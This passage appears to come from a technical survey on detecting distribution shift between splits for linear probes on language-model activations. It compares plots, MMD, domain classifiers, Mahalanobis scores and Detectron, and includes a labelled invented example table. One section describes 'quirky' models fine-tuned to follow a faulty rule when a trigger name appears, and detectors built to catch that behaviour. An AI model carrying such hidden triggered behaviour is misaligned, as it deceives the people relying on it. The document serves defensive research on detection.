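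A measure used by Johnston and colleagues helps to explain this. They divide the squared distance between two groups' means by the total variance:

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / tr(Σ)

In d dimensions, the squared gap between the means along a random direction averages ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²/d, and the variance averages tr(Σ)/d. S is therefore roughly the squared gap along a typical random direction, in units of the variance. Few of their detectors did badly when S was above 0.1. At S = 0.1, the means are only about 0.32 standard deviations apart along a typical direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.59. A detector that uses every direction can separate groups that overlap almost completely along a random one.

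PCA chooses its axes by variance, which may have nothing to do with the difference between splits. The axes also depend on which questions the researcher uses to fit them. Suppose the training activations have variances of 20 and 5 along their first two components and 1 along a third direction u. The test activations have the same variances, but their mean is shifted by 6 along u. The midpoint between the two means is three standard deviations from each, so a classifier could separate the splits almost perfectly. If a fraction p of the fitting data comes from the test split, the gap adds p(1 − p) × 36 to that data's variance along u.

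| Questions used to fit the axes | Variance along u | Shift on the plot? |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 1 | No |
| Equal numbers from each split | 10 | Yes, as the second component |
| 20,000 training and 359 test | 1.6 | No |

Axes fitted on training data stay fixed as new questions arrive, and they show how the new questions spread along the directions in which the training questions differ most. They can miss a shift in a direction where the training questions barely vary. Axes fitted on an equal mixture of training and test questions are better at revealing a large gap of any kind, but they depend on the test questions. Either choice can be reasonable if the researcher states it. Fitting separate axes for each split is a mistake because the two plots then show different directions.

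The share of variance that the training axes capture in new questions is a useful number to put beside the plot. If they capture 30% for training-set questions left out of the fit and 12% for test questions, the test questions vary more in other directions. The two shares are comparable only if they come from the same fitted axes. *Beyond Accuracy* tested how well a fitted subspace captured other maths problems from the same corpus, and then problems from a second corpus. It fitted the subspace on 3,750 problems for the first test and 7,500 for the second, so it warns that the results do not isolate the effect of changing corpus.

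### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE tries to preserve neighbours instead of directions. For each point i, it gives every other point j an affinity

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

where d is the distance between two points and σᵢ sets how far the neighbourhood of i reaches. The user chooses the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours, and the algorithm sets σᵢ to match. It then places the points in two dimensions, computes affinities there from 1/(1 + distance²), and moves the points until the two sets of affinities agree as well as it can make them. Neighbours in the original space tend to remain neighbours on the plot, but the gaps between clusters are unreliable.

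The formula shows why. Adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−C/2σᵢ²), which cancels, so the plot does not change. Suppose squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same cluster. If we add 1,000 to both squared distances, points in different clusters are only 0.15% further apart than points in the same cluster, but t-SNE draws the same islands. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot could also have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They add that the property may help filter out high-dimensional noise, so the islands are not necessarily false.

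Bergam and colleagues' result on outliers is more worrying for a comparison of splits. They measure how far a point stands out by the widest gap a flat boundary can leave between it and all the others, relative to the spread of the others. In any t-SNE plot of many points, this number is at most about 3.3, however extreme the outlier, and in practice it seldom exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. They also added 1,100 distant outliers to embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, and t-SNE absorbed them without disturbing the clusters. A t-SNE plot could therefore place test questions unlike anything in training in the middle of the training points.

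UMAP is also based on each point's neighbours, but de Bodt and colleagues explain that it pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE, which makes clusters tighter. In preliminary experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP produced very similar plots for real data and for an imitation of it with much weaker clusters.

Neither method, in its usual form, produces a formula for placing new points, so a researcher cannot fit the map on training questions and add the test questions afterwards. All the splits have to be fitted together, so the test questions affect where the training questions land. The researcher should report the number of questions from each split, the perplexity and the random seed.

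These methods are still useful for finding groups of questions to read. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE and UMAP showed recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics, while PCA produced a vague cloud. De Bodt and colleagues recommend such plots for generating hypotheses to test by other means, and for catching errors such as duplicated samples and wrong labels.

### Tweets labelled by emoticon and by hand

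In an early attempt to use a PCA plot to detect a shift between splits, *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) examined Sentiment140, a collection of tweets from 2009. For the training set, the dataset's creators labelled 1.6 million tweets automatically, according to whether each contained a happy or a sad emoticon, and then deleted the emoticons. The test set has 359 tweets, which were found by searching for a list of subjects and labelled by hand.

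Vargas and colleagues collected final-layer activations from six language models and plotted the first two principal components of each. The two sets of tweets separated clearly for GPT-2, Falcon 7B and Llama-2 7B, with some overlap for RoBERTa-base and Falcon 1B, and not for the sixth model. The paper does not state what mixture of tweets was used to compute the components, which could have affected how clear the gaps looked. Vargas and colleagues argue that if two sets of activations have different distributions, the texts must too. This is correct because the model is a fixed function of the text, but texts with different distributions can still produce activations with the same distribution.

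Vargas and colleagues also suggest that larger models separate the sets better. GPT-2 fits this pattern poorly, since its standard version has about a tenth as many parameters as Falcon 1B but separated the tweets more clearly. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern is only a correlation and that the models' training data may explain it.

An appendix gives a more precise measure, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on GPT-2's activations to tell which set a tweet came from (a domain classifier). It used 200 tweets from each set for training and 319 others for testing. Its accuracy was 91.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy was still 86.9% with an untrained, randomly initialised GPT-2, and it was 92.3% with a version fine-tuned on the emoticon tweets.

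So most of the visible difference seems to come from surface properties of the tweets, perhaps length or particular words, that affect even a random network's activations. Those properties were of little use for classifying sentiment. A probe trained on the random network's activations for 300 hand-labelled tweets classified 57.8% of the others correctly, compared with 86.3% using the trained network's activations.

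The sentiment results for the trained GPT-2 show how much harm the shift did:

| Training method | Accuracy on unseen emoticon tweets | Accuracy on hand-labelled tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, 20,000 emoticon tweets | 76.4% | 78.7% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model, 20,000 emoticon tweets | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Linear probe, 300 hand-labelled tweets | – | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model, 300 hand-labelled tweets | – | 83.7% |
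| Fine-tuning on emoticon tweets, then a new probe on 300 hand-labelled tweets | – | 84.7% |

The probe trained on emoticon tweets was slightly more accurate on the hand-labelled tweets than on emoticon tweets, despite an obvious shift between the two in the plots. Rejecting the probe because the plots suggested its accuracy would fall would therefore have been a mistake. But the probe trained on hand-labelled tweets was 7.6 percentage points more accurate on them, so training on emoticon tweets did lower accuracy.

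Errors in the emoticon labels could account for the first result. Some tweets contained only a username after the emoticon was removed, so identical inputs could have opposite labels. If 4% of the emoticon labels were wrong, independently of the probe's own mistakes, a probe with a true accuracy of 78.7% would score 76.4%. Vargas and colleagues suggest instead that the hand-labelled tweets are closer to the text GPT-2 was trained on.

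They also argue that a probe trained on hand-labelled tweets beats fine-tuning on emoticon tweets, by 86.3% to 84.1% (p = 0.007). The 86.3% is an average over 50 reshufflings of the same 359 tweets, with 59 held out each time, but the significance test treats the 50 results as independent. An accuracy of about 85% on 359 tweets has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a gap of 2.2 points is weak evidence.

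The paper calls its method "an ad hoc qualitative measure", not a principled test statistic. Its main lesson for probes is probably that a shift can be obvious on a plot and easy to classify but do only modest damage.

### Easy questions and hard questions

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, plotted splits that it had deliberately made different in difficulty. Its experiments built on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which fine-tuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" did. The aim was to detect Bob-like behaviour on hard questions using a detector fitted only on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt.

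In the follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B in the same way but replaced the two names with two larger sets of names. The training split had the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test split had the hardest quarter and twelve new names of each type. EleutherAI then plotted the activations at layers 1, 16 and 28 with PCA and UMAP.

In one dataset, each question was whether a city's population was above some number, and questions about smaller cities counted as harder. At layer 1, the activations formed clusters that matched none of the groups EleutherAI had defined. At layer 16, the first component separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the second largely separated the easy training questions from the hard Alice-like test questions. EleutherAI suggests that the second component might track the logarithm of the population.

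On the sentiment dataset, the plots for layers 1 and 16 showed little or no separation between easy and hard questions, though true and false examples did separate at layer 16. The questions differed in difficulty as designed, but that difference either had little effect on the activations or lay in directions that the plots left out.

In SciQ, a set of science questions, the labels unintentionally tracked difficulty, with over 95% of the easy questions labelled "true" and over 95% of the hard ones labelled "false". The odds of "true" therefore fell from more than 19:1 to less than 1:19, a factor of at least 361, so a threshold set on the easy questions would be useless on the hard ones. EleutherAI's detectors all struggled on SciQ, which EleutherAI attributes to the label flip.

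Johnston and colleagues later put the SciQ flip at over 99% and found another in the population data, where every easy Alice-like question they counted had the label "true" and none of the hard ones did. If the earlier plots used data with the same flip, the second component may have tracked the label instead of the city's size. EleutherAI describes separate directions for difficulty and truth, which counts against this explanation. But difficulty, label and names all changed together between the easy and hard Alice-like questions, so a plot of those questions alone cannot show whether the component tracked label or size.

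The plots were also a poor guide to which detectors would work. On the population questions, where the plots showed a clear shift, the best-known simple detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 when it combined all the layers. This detector measures how far an activation lies from the mean of the easy questions, adjusted for their spread. On sentiment, where the plots showed no visible shift, Johnston and colleagues' detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.488 for the same model. The comparison is only suggestive because these detectors look for unusual behaviour, whereas probes here predict correctness.

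EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* found that detection was much poorer on Llama 3.1 8B than on Mistral for everything except arithmetic. The measure S tracked detector performance well and was lower for Llama. SciQ was an exception in the later paper, where its groups were well separated but detection was poor, perhaps because of its labels.

### Reading overlap as a match

People still treat overlap on a plot as evidence that splits match. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent searches for better training data. In one example, where the task is to identify the author of a passage, Du and colleagues embedded 1,000 texts from the training and validation data and 1,000 from the test set with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate text-embedding model. They normalised the vectors to equal length and ran t-SNE with a perplexity of 30. The two groups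 were thoroughly mixed in the plot, and they concluded that the test distribution is close to the training distribution under that embedding model.

The conclusion may well be right, since competition organisers often draw the test set at random from the same pool as the training set. The plot adds little evidence for it, because t-SNE can hide even extreme outliers and normalising the embeddings removes any difference in their length. The plot also shows how the embedding model represents the texts, which may differ from how the model that will classify them does. Du and colleagues also suggest that the overlap helps to explain why public text from elsewhere could help with the task, but this does not follow, because the plot contains no such text.

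### Plotting the probe's own score

The most informative axis for a given probe is its score, w·h + b. A researcher can plot the score horizontally, then remove the component along w from every activation and plot the first principal component of what remains vertically. A horizontal gap between the splits means that the scores have shifted, so the threshold needs checking. If the gap is only vertical, the scores have not shifted, but the relationship between score and label may have changed.

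Drawing the same plot for two random halves of the training questions, with equal numbers of points, shows how large a gap chance can produce. If labels are available, colouring the points by label as well as by split would show a flip like the one in SciQ. Without labels, no plot can show a change like the broken marathon record.

To look for differences that PCA misses, a researcher can use labels to choose the axes, as Stacey and colleagues did for one of their plots, or choose the direction that best separates the two splits. However, when activations have more entries than there are questions, some direction will perfectly separate even two random halves of one split. The plot should therefore show only questions that were not used to choose the axes. How accurately the splits can be separated on those questions is the basis of a formal test.

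## Statistical tests and distances between splits

Readers of a plot have to judge by eye whether the gap between two splits is large. A distance measures the gap as a number, and a statistical test adds a p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least that large if both splits came from the same distribution. The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so a tiny difference gives a small p-value when there are enough of them, and a large difference may not when there are only twenty.

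Statistical tests and distances are both harder to use on activations, which have thousands of entries, often more than there are questions. With so many entries, several standard formulas give large values even for two random halves of one split. No published study seems to have compared these methods on the activations used by a language-model probe, so the evidence comes from images and medical data, and the rest has to be calculated.

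### Means and covariances

The simplest distance takes the average activation of each split and measures the gap between the averages, ‖m_A − m_B‖. It is never zero in practice. If splits of n_A and n_B questions come from one distribution with covariance Σ, the expected squared gap is

tr(Σ) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

Even when nothing has shifted, the expected squared distance between the mean embeddings of two splits is tr(Σ)(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where Σ is the covariance of the embeddings and n_A and n_B are the numbers of questions. With 4,096 uncorrelated entries of variance 1 and 1,000 questions per split, this is 4,096 × 0.002 = 8.2, which corresponds to a distance of 2.9. With 5,000 training questions and 200 test questions, it is 21.3, or a distance of 4.6. A small test split therefore looks further from the training split than a large one does. Johnston and colleagues divide by tr(Σ) in their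 measure S, which removes the units and leaves a chance level of 1/n_A + 1/n_B. For 1,000 questions per split, that is 0.002, far below 0.1, the value of S above which few of their detectors did badly.

The gap can also miss a shift that matters to the probe. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the probe direction and the test activations shift by 0.2 along it. The scores shift by two standard deviations, but the squared gap rises by only 0.04, against a chance level of 8.2. The gap also misses differences in spread between splits with the same mean.

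The Fréchet distance adds the covariances. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, use it to measure how far an image generator's output drifts from that of the pretrained model during further training. The formula is

FD = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_B^½ Σ_A Σ_B^½)^½)

For activations with a single entry, this distance reduces to (μ_A − μ_B)² + (σ_A − σ_B)². For example, means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5 give 1.25. Differences between the splits that leave the mean and covariance unchanged do not affect it.

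The Fréchet distance is hard to estimate from small samples because it depends on the covariance matrices. For embeddings with 4,096 entries, each matrix contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers. An estimate from 200 questions has nonzero variance in at most 199 of the 4,096 directions. Two samples of 200 from the same distribution vary in almost entirely different directions, which increases the estimated distance between them. If the entries are uncorrelated with variance 1, the estimate is about 6,700, although the true distance is 0.

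Adding questions reduces the error slowly. When n is well above the number of entries d, the error is roughly d²/2n, which is still 84 with 100,000 questions per split. Most of the variance in real activations lies in fewer directions, so the error should be smaller, but the researcher has to measure it. Projecting both splits onto 50 principal components fitted on training questions cuts the error to about 1.35 with 1,000 questions per split, if each component has variance 1. As in a PCA plot, the projection removes any shift outside those 50 directions.

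### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) describe in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, needs no covariance matrix. It compares how similar questions are within each split with how similar they are across the two:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are different questions from split A, b and b′ are different questions from split B, and k is a kernel, which measures similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the mean.

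The bandwidth s determines how far apart two activations can be and still count as similar. The median rule sets s to the median distance between points in the pooled data. For example, if split A has two questions with one-dimensional activations 0 and 1, and split B has two with activations 2 and 3, the median distance is 1.5. The pair within each split has k = exp(−1/2.25) = 0.64, and the four pairs across the splits have an average k of 0.25, so MMD² = 0.64 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.78.

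A permutation test shows whether 0.78 is unusual. The researcher pools the questions, splits them into two groups of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. Grouping 0 with 2 gives −0.63, and grouping 0 with 3 gives −0.15. The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each point's similarity to itself. The real grouping has the largest of the three possible values, so p = 1/3, and four questions can never give a significant result at the 5% level. Real splits have too many groupings to try them all, so researchers draw about 1,000 at random. With exactly 1,000 draws, they compute p by adding one to the number of random values at least as large as the real one and dividing by 1,001.

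*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018), a comparison of shift detectors on images, writes the kernel as exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ) and applies the median rule by setting σ to the median distance. Following this literally, with unsquared distances, causes problems on activations. Two random activations with 4,096 uncorrelated entries of variance 1 are about 90 apart, so the exponent is about −8,192/90 and every kernel value is effectively zero. Using the median of the squared distances avoids this.

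Even with the right bandwidth, the test can detect fewer kinds of difference in high dimensions. The squared distances in this example average 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181, so nearly every kernel value is close to exp(−1), or 0.37. Over this range the kernel is almost linear in the squared distance. Most of the terms then cancel, and MMD² is about S/e, or 0.37S, where S is the ratio that Johnston and colleagues compute from the means alone. The test therefore barely detects a change in spread along a few directions. The effect should be weaker for real activations, which have a few dominant directions.

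Tests can still detect large differences despite these problems. Gretton and colleagues compared gene-expression data from normal and tumour tissue, with 25 samples per tissue and 12,600 measurements per sample. Their MMD test missed the difference in about 1% of runs, while a t-test for a difference in means missed it every time. Subtler shifts are harder to detect. Rabanser and colleagues tested simulated shifts such as noise, rotation and missing classes on two image datasets. With 100 test images, MMD detected 28% of the shifts from raw pixels and 43% after an untrained neural network had reduced each image to 32 numbers.

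In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) used MMD to compare small networks' internal representations of 1,000 handwritten digits before and after an attack altered the images. They used a median bandwidth for each comparison and 1,000 permutations. Separate bandwidths are fine for p-values, but they put the MMD values on different scales, so anyone ranking several pairs of splits by MMD should use one bandwidth for all of them.

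They interpret a p-value near 1 as a sign that the attack left the representations essentially unchanged, and the same idea can help detect leakage. Two independent samples from one distribution would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Values close to 1 arise when the samples are more alike than independent samples usually are, as with an image and its slightly altered copy. A p-value of 0.99 between training and test questions is therefore a reason to look for near-copies, although mild leakage will seldom produce a value that high.

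### The domain classifier

A domain classifier learns which features separate the splits, so no one has to choose a kernel. The test in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) labels activations from one split 0 and those from the other 1, shuffles them, and divides them into two parts. It trains a classifier on the first part and measures its accuracy on the second. If the splits have the same distribution, the number of correct predictions follows a binomial distribution with probability ½, which gives the p-value directly.

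They also derive the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + δ and the second part has n questions, then at the 5% level

power ≈ Φ((δ√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − δ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a classifier that is right 55% of the time, 200 questions give a 41% chance of detection and 1,000 give 94%. Every question kept for this measurement is one fewer for training the classifier, which is costly when there are few questions. In the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, a domain classifier detected only 21% of the shifts with 100 test images, but 67% with 10,000.

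Accuracy also ignores the classifier's confidence, since a correct answer counts the same whether the classifier is 51% or 99% sure. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the predicted probabilities instead, so its statistic approximates that of the likelihood-ratio test, the most powerful test when both distributions are known.

The proxy A-distance converts the classifier's error ε into a distance:

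d = 2(1 − 2ε)

The proxy A-distance is 0 when the classifier's error is 0.5, 1.6 when the error is 0.10, and 2 when the classifier separates the splits perfectly. Vargas and colleagues' classifier separated the two kinds of tweet with 91.4% accuracy, which gives a distance of 1.66, but their sentiment probe did no worse on the second kind.

The proxy A-distance between two splits is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell them apart. If the splits differ in size, ε has to be the average of the error rates on each split. With 9,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, a classifier that always answers "training" has an overall error of 0.10, which would give a distance of 1.6. Its error rates on the two splits are 0 and 1, which average 0.5 and give the correct distance of 0.

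The other mistake is to measure ε on the questions used to train the classifier. With 4,096-entry vectors, even two random halves of a 4,000-question split would then have the maximum distance of 2.

The formula comes from work on how far a classifier's error can rise in a new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that, with high probability,

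target error ≤ source error + ½d + C + λ

C accounts for the error in estimating d from a finite sample. λ is the combined source and target error of the single classifier that minimises their sum. In the early layers of the models Marks and Tegmark studied, true and false statements separate in opposite directions depending on whether the statements are plain or negated. λ is therefore large for probes restricted to that axis, because no single probe can classify both kinds correctly. Estimating λ requires target labels, so a small distance alone does not guarantee that a probe will generalise.

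The bound is too loose to give a useful error estimate for probes. With 10,000 unlabelled questions per domain and activation vectors of 4,096 entries, the term C is about 11, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Getting C below 0.1 would take more than 260 million questions per domain. The bound's d also differs from the proxy A-distance of a linear domain classifier, because d measures the largest difference between the domains in how often two probes disagree. Two linear probes disagree on a pair of wedges, which a single flat boundary generally cannot separate from the rest of the space.

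A domain classifier helps identify questions to read. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the original training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that most people assume was split randomly. Many of the images that the classifier most confidently assigned to the test set were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred.

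### Transport distance and the probe's own score

An optimal transport distance, also called the earth mover's or Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that points would have to travel to turn one distribution into another. For two samples of equal size, the calculation pairs each point in one with a point in the other so that the total distance is as small as possible.

The Wasserstein distance works poorly on full activations. In the earlier example with 4,096 uncorrelated entries, any two activations are about 90.5 apart, so even the best pairing of two samples from one distribution leaves paired activations nearly 90 apart on average. Shifting the mean by 6 units raises the typical distance only to 90.7. Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, a study of radio-signal data, note that distances between distributions need far more data in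 high dimensions, and they reduce the data with UMAP before applying the Wasserstein distance. UMAP can distort gaps between groups, so reducing the data with fixed linear axes is safer for a probe.

The most useful axis for comparing the splits is the probe's own score. The transport distance is easy to compute there, as the average gap between the two splits' scores after sorting each split and pairing the scores in order. For the five invented scores that all dropped by 2.5, it is 2.5. An alternative for one-dimensional data is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions. For the same five scores it is 0.8, because all the lowered scores are at or below −0.5 but only one of the originals is. A KS value of 0.21 means that, at some threshold, the probe would flag 21 percentage points more of one split than of the other.

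Rabanser and colleagues' results favour running a KS test on the probe's output. Their best method overall applied KS tests to the outputs of the classifier already in use. With 200 test images, it detected 51% of the shifts, compared with 45% for the best version of MMD and 28% for the domain classifier. It needed one KS test for each of the ten classes and a correction for multiple testing, whereas a linear probe has one output and needs only one test. The method still missed mild noise added to the images about 90% of the time, even with 10,000 images. A KS test on a linear probe's output also can't detect activations shifting perpendicular to the probe direction.

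### Scores for single questions

A test on whole splits does not show which questions are unusual. The Mahalanobis distance does this by measuring how far an activation h lies from the training mean, relative to the training spread in that direction:

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Moving 5 units gives a Mahalanobis distance D of 1 along a direction with a standard deviation of 5, and a D of 10 along one with a standard deviation of 0.5. EleutherAI's best-known detector uses this distance.

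The squared Mahalanobis distance D² requires the inverse of Σ, which does not exist when there are fewer questions than entries. Adding a small constant to the diagonal or projecting onto principal components solves that problem. With slightly more questions than entries, the inverse exists but can still be badly estimated. With 5,000 normally distributed training activations of 4,096 entries each, the average D² is about 4,095 for the training questions but about 22,700 for new questions from the same distribution. A cut-off based on the training questions would therefore flag almost every new question as unusual. Researchers should set the cut-off on source questions that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

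For example, the cut-off could be the 95th percentile of D among those questions. Then about 25 of 500 questions from an unshifted split should exceed it, and 75 would be strong evidence of a shift. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) instead uses a KS test to compare the whole distribution of scores. It uses a relative distance, which is an activation's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the training data as a whole.

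Mahalanobis distance assumes that the training activations form a single cluster. If they form two equal-sized clusters centred at −5 and 5, a new activation at 0 lies at the mean and scores 0, although no training activation is near it. The distance to the nearest training activation, or to the k-th nearest, is about 5.

Nearest-neighbour distance needs no covariance matrix, and very short distances reveal near-copies. But in 4,096 uncorrelated dimensions, the nearest of 1,000 activations is only about 4% closer than a typical one, so the ranking of questions is mostly noise unless the activations vary mainly in a few directions. The distance to the nearest neighbour also shrinks as the training set grows, so every split needs the same reference set. Each question in that set is its own nearest neighbour at distance 0, which is another reason to set the cut-off on separate source questions.

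None of these scores measures whether the probe is wrong about a question. For example, simple sums might well lie far from any trivia question, yet the probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia ranked them well.

### Tests for harmful shift

Any test for a difference between distributions can flag a harmless one. Rabanser and colleagues judged the shift in MNIST's sixes harmless. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of objects turned by 0 to 175 degrees and applied it to the same objects turned by 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. To identify harmful shifts, they labelled the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigned to the new data and checked the original classifier's accuracy on those. This still required labels, but only a hundredth to a thousandth as many as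 there were samples.

Detectron, a method from Ginsberg and colleagues, starts from the idea that if several classifiers all fit the training data but give different answers on new data, the training data don't determine the right answers there.

1. Train a second classifier of the same type on the same training data, with an extra penalty for agreeing with the original classifier on the new, unlabelled examples. The penalty has a weight of 1/(m + 1) for each of the m new examples, so that disagreeing on all of them is worth less than getting one more training example right. Stop training if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5%.
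2. Remove the new examples on which the two disagree, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat up to five times, and record the share of examples on which any classifier disagreed with the original.
3. Do the same 100 times with fresh source examples in place of the new ones.
4. Report a harmful shift if the disagreement on the new examples is higher than in 95 of the 100 source runs.

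A variant compares how uncertain the group of classifiers is, instead of how often its members disagree. Ginsberg and colleagues tested both on three shifts that they knew to be harmful. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set for an image benchmark, on which accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.77. Camelyon 17 has tissue images from a new hospital, where accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.81. The third dataset has heart-disease records from different countries, and a tree-based classifier's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.70. These are the shares of runs in which each test detected the shift from 50 examples, with false alarms set at 5%:

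| Test | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon 17 | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's outputs | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Domain classifier | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Detectron, uncertainty variant | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-10.1, three of the other four tests detected the shift no more often than their 5% false-alarm rate, even though accuracy dropped by ten points. Detectron detected the Camelyon shift in 97% of runs with only ten examples. So a non-significant result from 50 questions gives almost no reassurance, at least with the older tests.

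However, the results don't show that Detectron ignores harmless shifts. All three shifts were harmful, so a test that detected every difference would have scored just as well. A fair check would include harmless shifts, such as the rotated objects.

Detectron may also not work on linear probes without changes. With 2,000 training questions, 100 new ones and activation vectors of 4,096 entries, a linear probe can fit the training labels perfectly and still disagree with the original probe on all 100 new questions. It can do the same with 100 source questions, so the disagreement is 100% in both cases and the test detects no shift. Ginsberg and colleagues observed the same effect in neural networks trained for too long. Regularisation, early stopping or projecting the activations onto fewer dimensions could prevent it.

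But restricting the probe too much causes a different failure. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a case where the true boundary is curved and the classifiers are linear. All linear classifiers that fit the training data then agree on the shifted data, but they can all be wrong. This could happen with a difference-of-means probe, because the training data almost completely determine it, leaving little room for disagreement. No published study seems to have tried Detectron on language-model probes.

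### A protocol for four splits

The choice of measure matters, so the researcher should make it before looking at the results. *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds little agreement on which measure of transferability is most reliable, and small changes to an experiment can alter the ranking. A reasonable plan uses one broad measure of the activations, such as a domain classifier, and one measure of the probe's scores, such as the KS statistic. Four splits make six pairs, so this plan requires twelve tests.

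1. Freeze the probe, including its layer and token, before running any comparison that involves the test split.
2. Draw the same number of questions from every split, because the chance level of most distances depends on sample size. Fit any scaling or principal components on training questions only, and use one kernel bandwidth throughout if MMD is among the measures.
3. Score the training questions with probes that did not train on them, for example by fitting on four fifths and scoring the remaining fifth. A probe usually separates its own training questions too well, so their scores would differ from those of new questions even without a shift.
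4. Build a baseline by repeatedly drawing two non-overlapping random samples of the same size from the training split and computing both measures. This gives the values that chance produces for this model and these questions.
5. Permute questions, not rows. If each question contributes four nearly identical rows, shuffling rows makes the sample seem four times larger than it is, and a nominal 5% test gives false alarms about 33% of the time. When several questions share a scenario, permute whole scenarios. The domain classifier also needs all the rows of a question in the same part of its data.
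6. Correct for the number of tests. Six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so twelve tests need p below 0.05/12 = 0.0042. With only 100 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, so no result could pass.
7. Report the p-value and the size of the difference separately. A domain classifier with 52% accuracy on 10,000 held-out questions has a p-value of about 0.00003 and a proxy A-distance of 0.08.

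The figures in the next table are invented. A team has trained a probe on trivia and drawn its search split at random from the same source. The validation and test questions come from users of a product, but the team changed the prompt template between collecting the two. The team compares 500 questions from each split. For each pair of splits, it trains a domain classifier on half of the 1,000 questions and tests it on the other half. The p-values come from 9,999 permutations, so the smallest possible value is 0.0001.

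| Pair (invented data) | Domain classifier accuracy | Proxy A-distance | p | KS statistic for probe scores | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and search | 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| Training and validation | 0.86 | 1.44 | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Training and test | 0.88 | 1.52 | 0.0001 | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Search and validation | 0.85 | 1.40 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Search and test | 0.87 | 1.48 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
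| Validation and test | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.0010 | 0.21 | 0.0001 |
| Baseline: random training samples, 95th percentile | 0.54 | 0.16 | – | 0.09 | – |

The training and search splits match, as expected after a random shuffle. The domain classifier easily separates trivia from users' questions, but the probe gives the trivia and validation questions almost the same distribution of scores. If the team had looked only at the A-distance, it would have worried far more about the difference between trivia and users' questions than about the one between validation and test.

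The probe's scores instead suggest a shift between validation and test. Thresholding the score where the two splits differ most would assign about 60% of these questions to the right split, compared with 57% for the domain classifier, which had to find the relevant direction among thousands using only 500 questions. Depending on the threshold, the share of questions that the probe flags would differ by up to 21 percentage points between the two splits, so the threshold that the team set on the validation questions may not suit the test questions. Lower scores would be correct if the new template makes the questions harder for the model, so the team would need labels to tell whether the probe is at fault.

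## What a shift does to a linear probe

A linear probe scores each activation by its position along the probe direction w. A shift can therefore harm the probe by moving the scores relative to the threshold, or by reducing how well they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. If the scores are roughly normal, two formulas give the sizes of these effects. The formulas also show why a distance between two splits can be very large when the probe works and zero when it fails.

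### AUROC from class means and spreads

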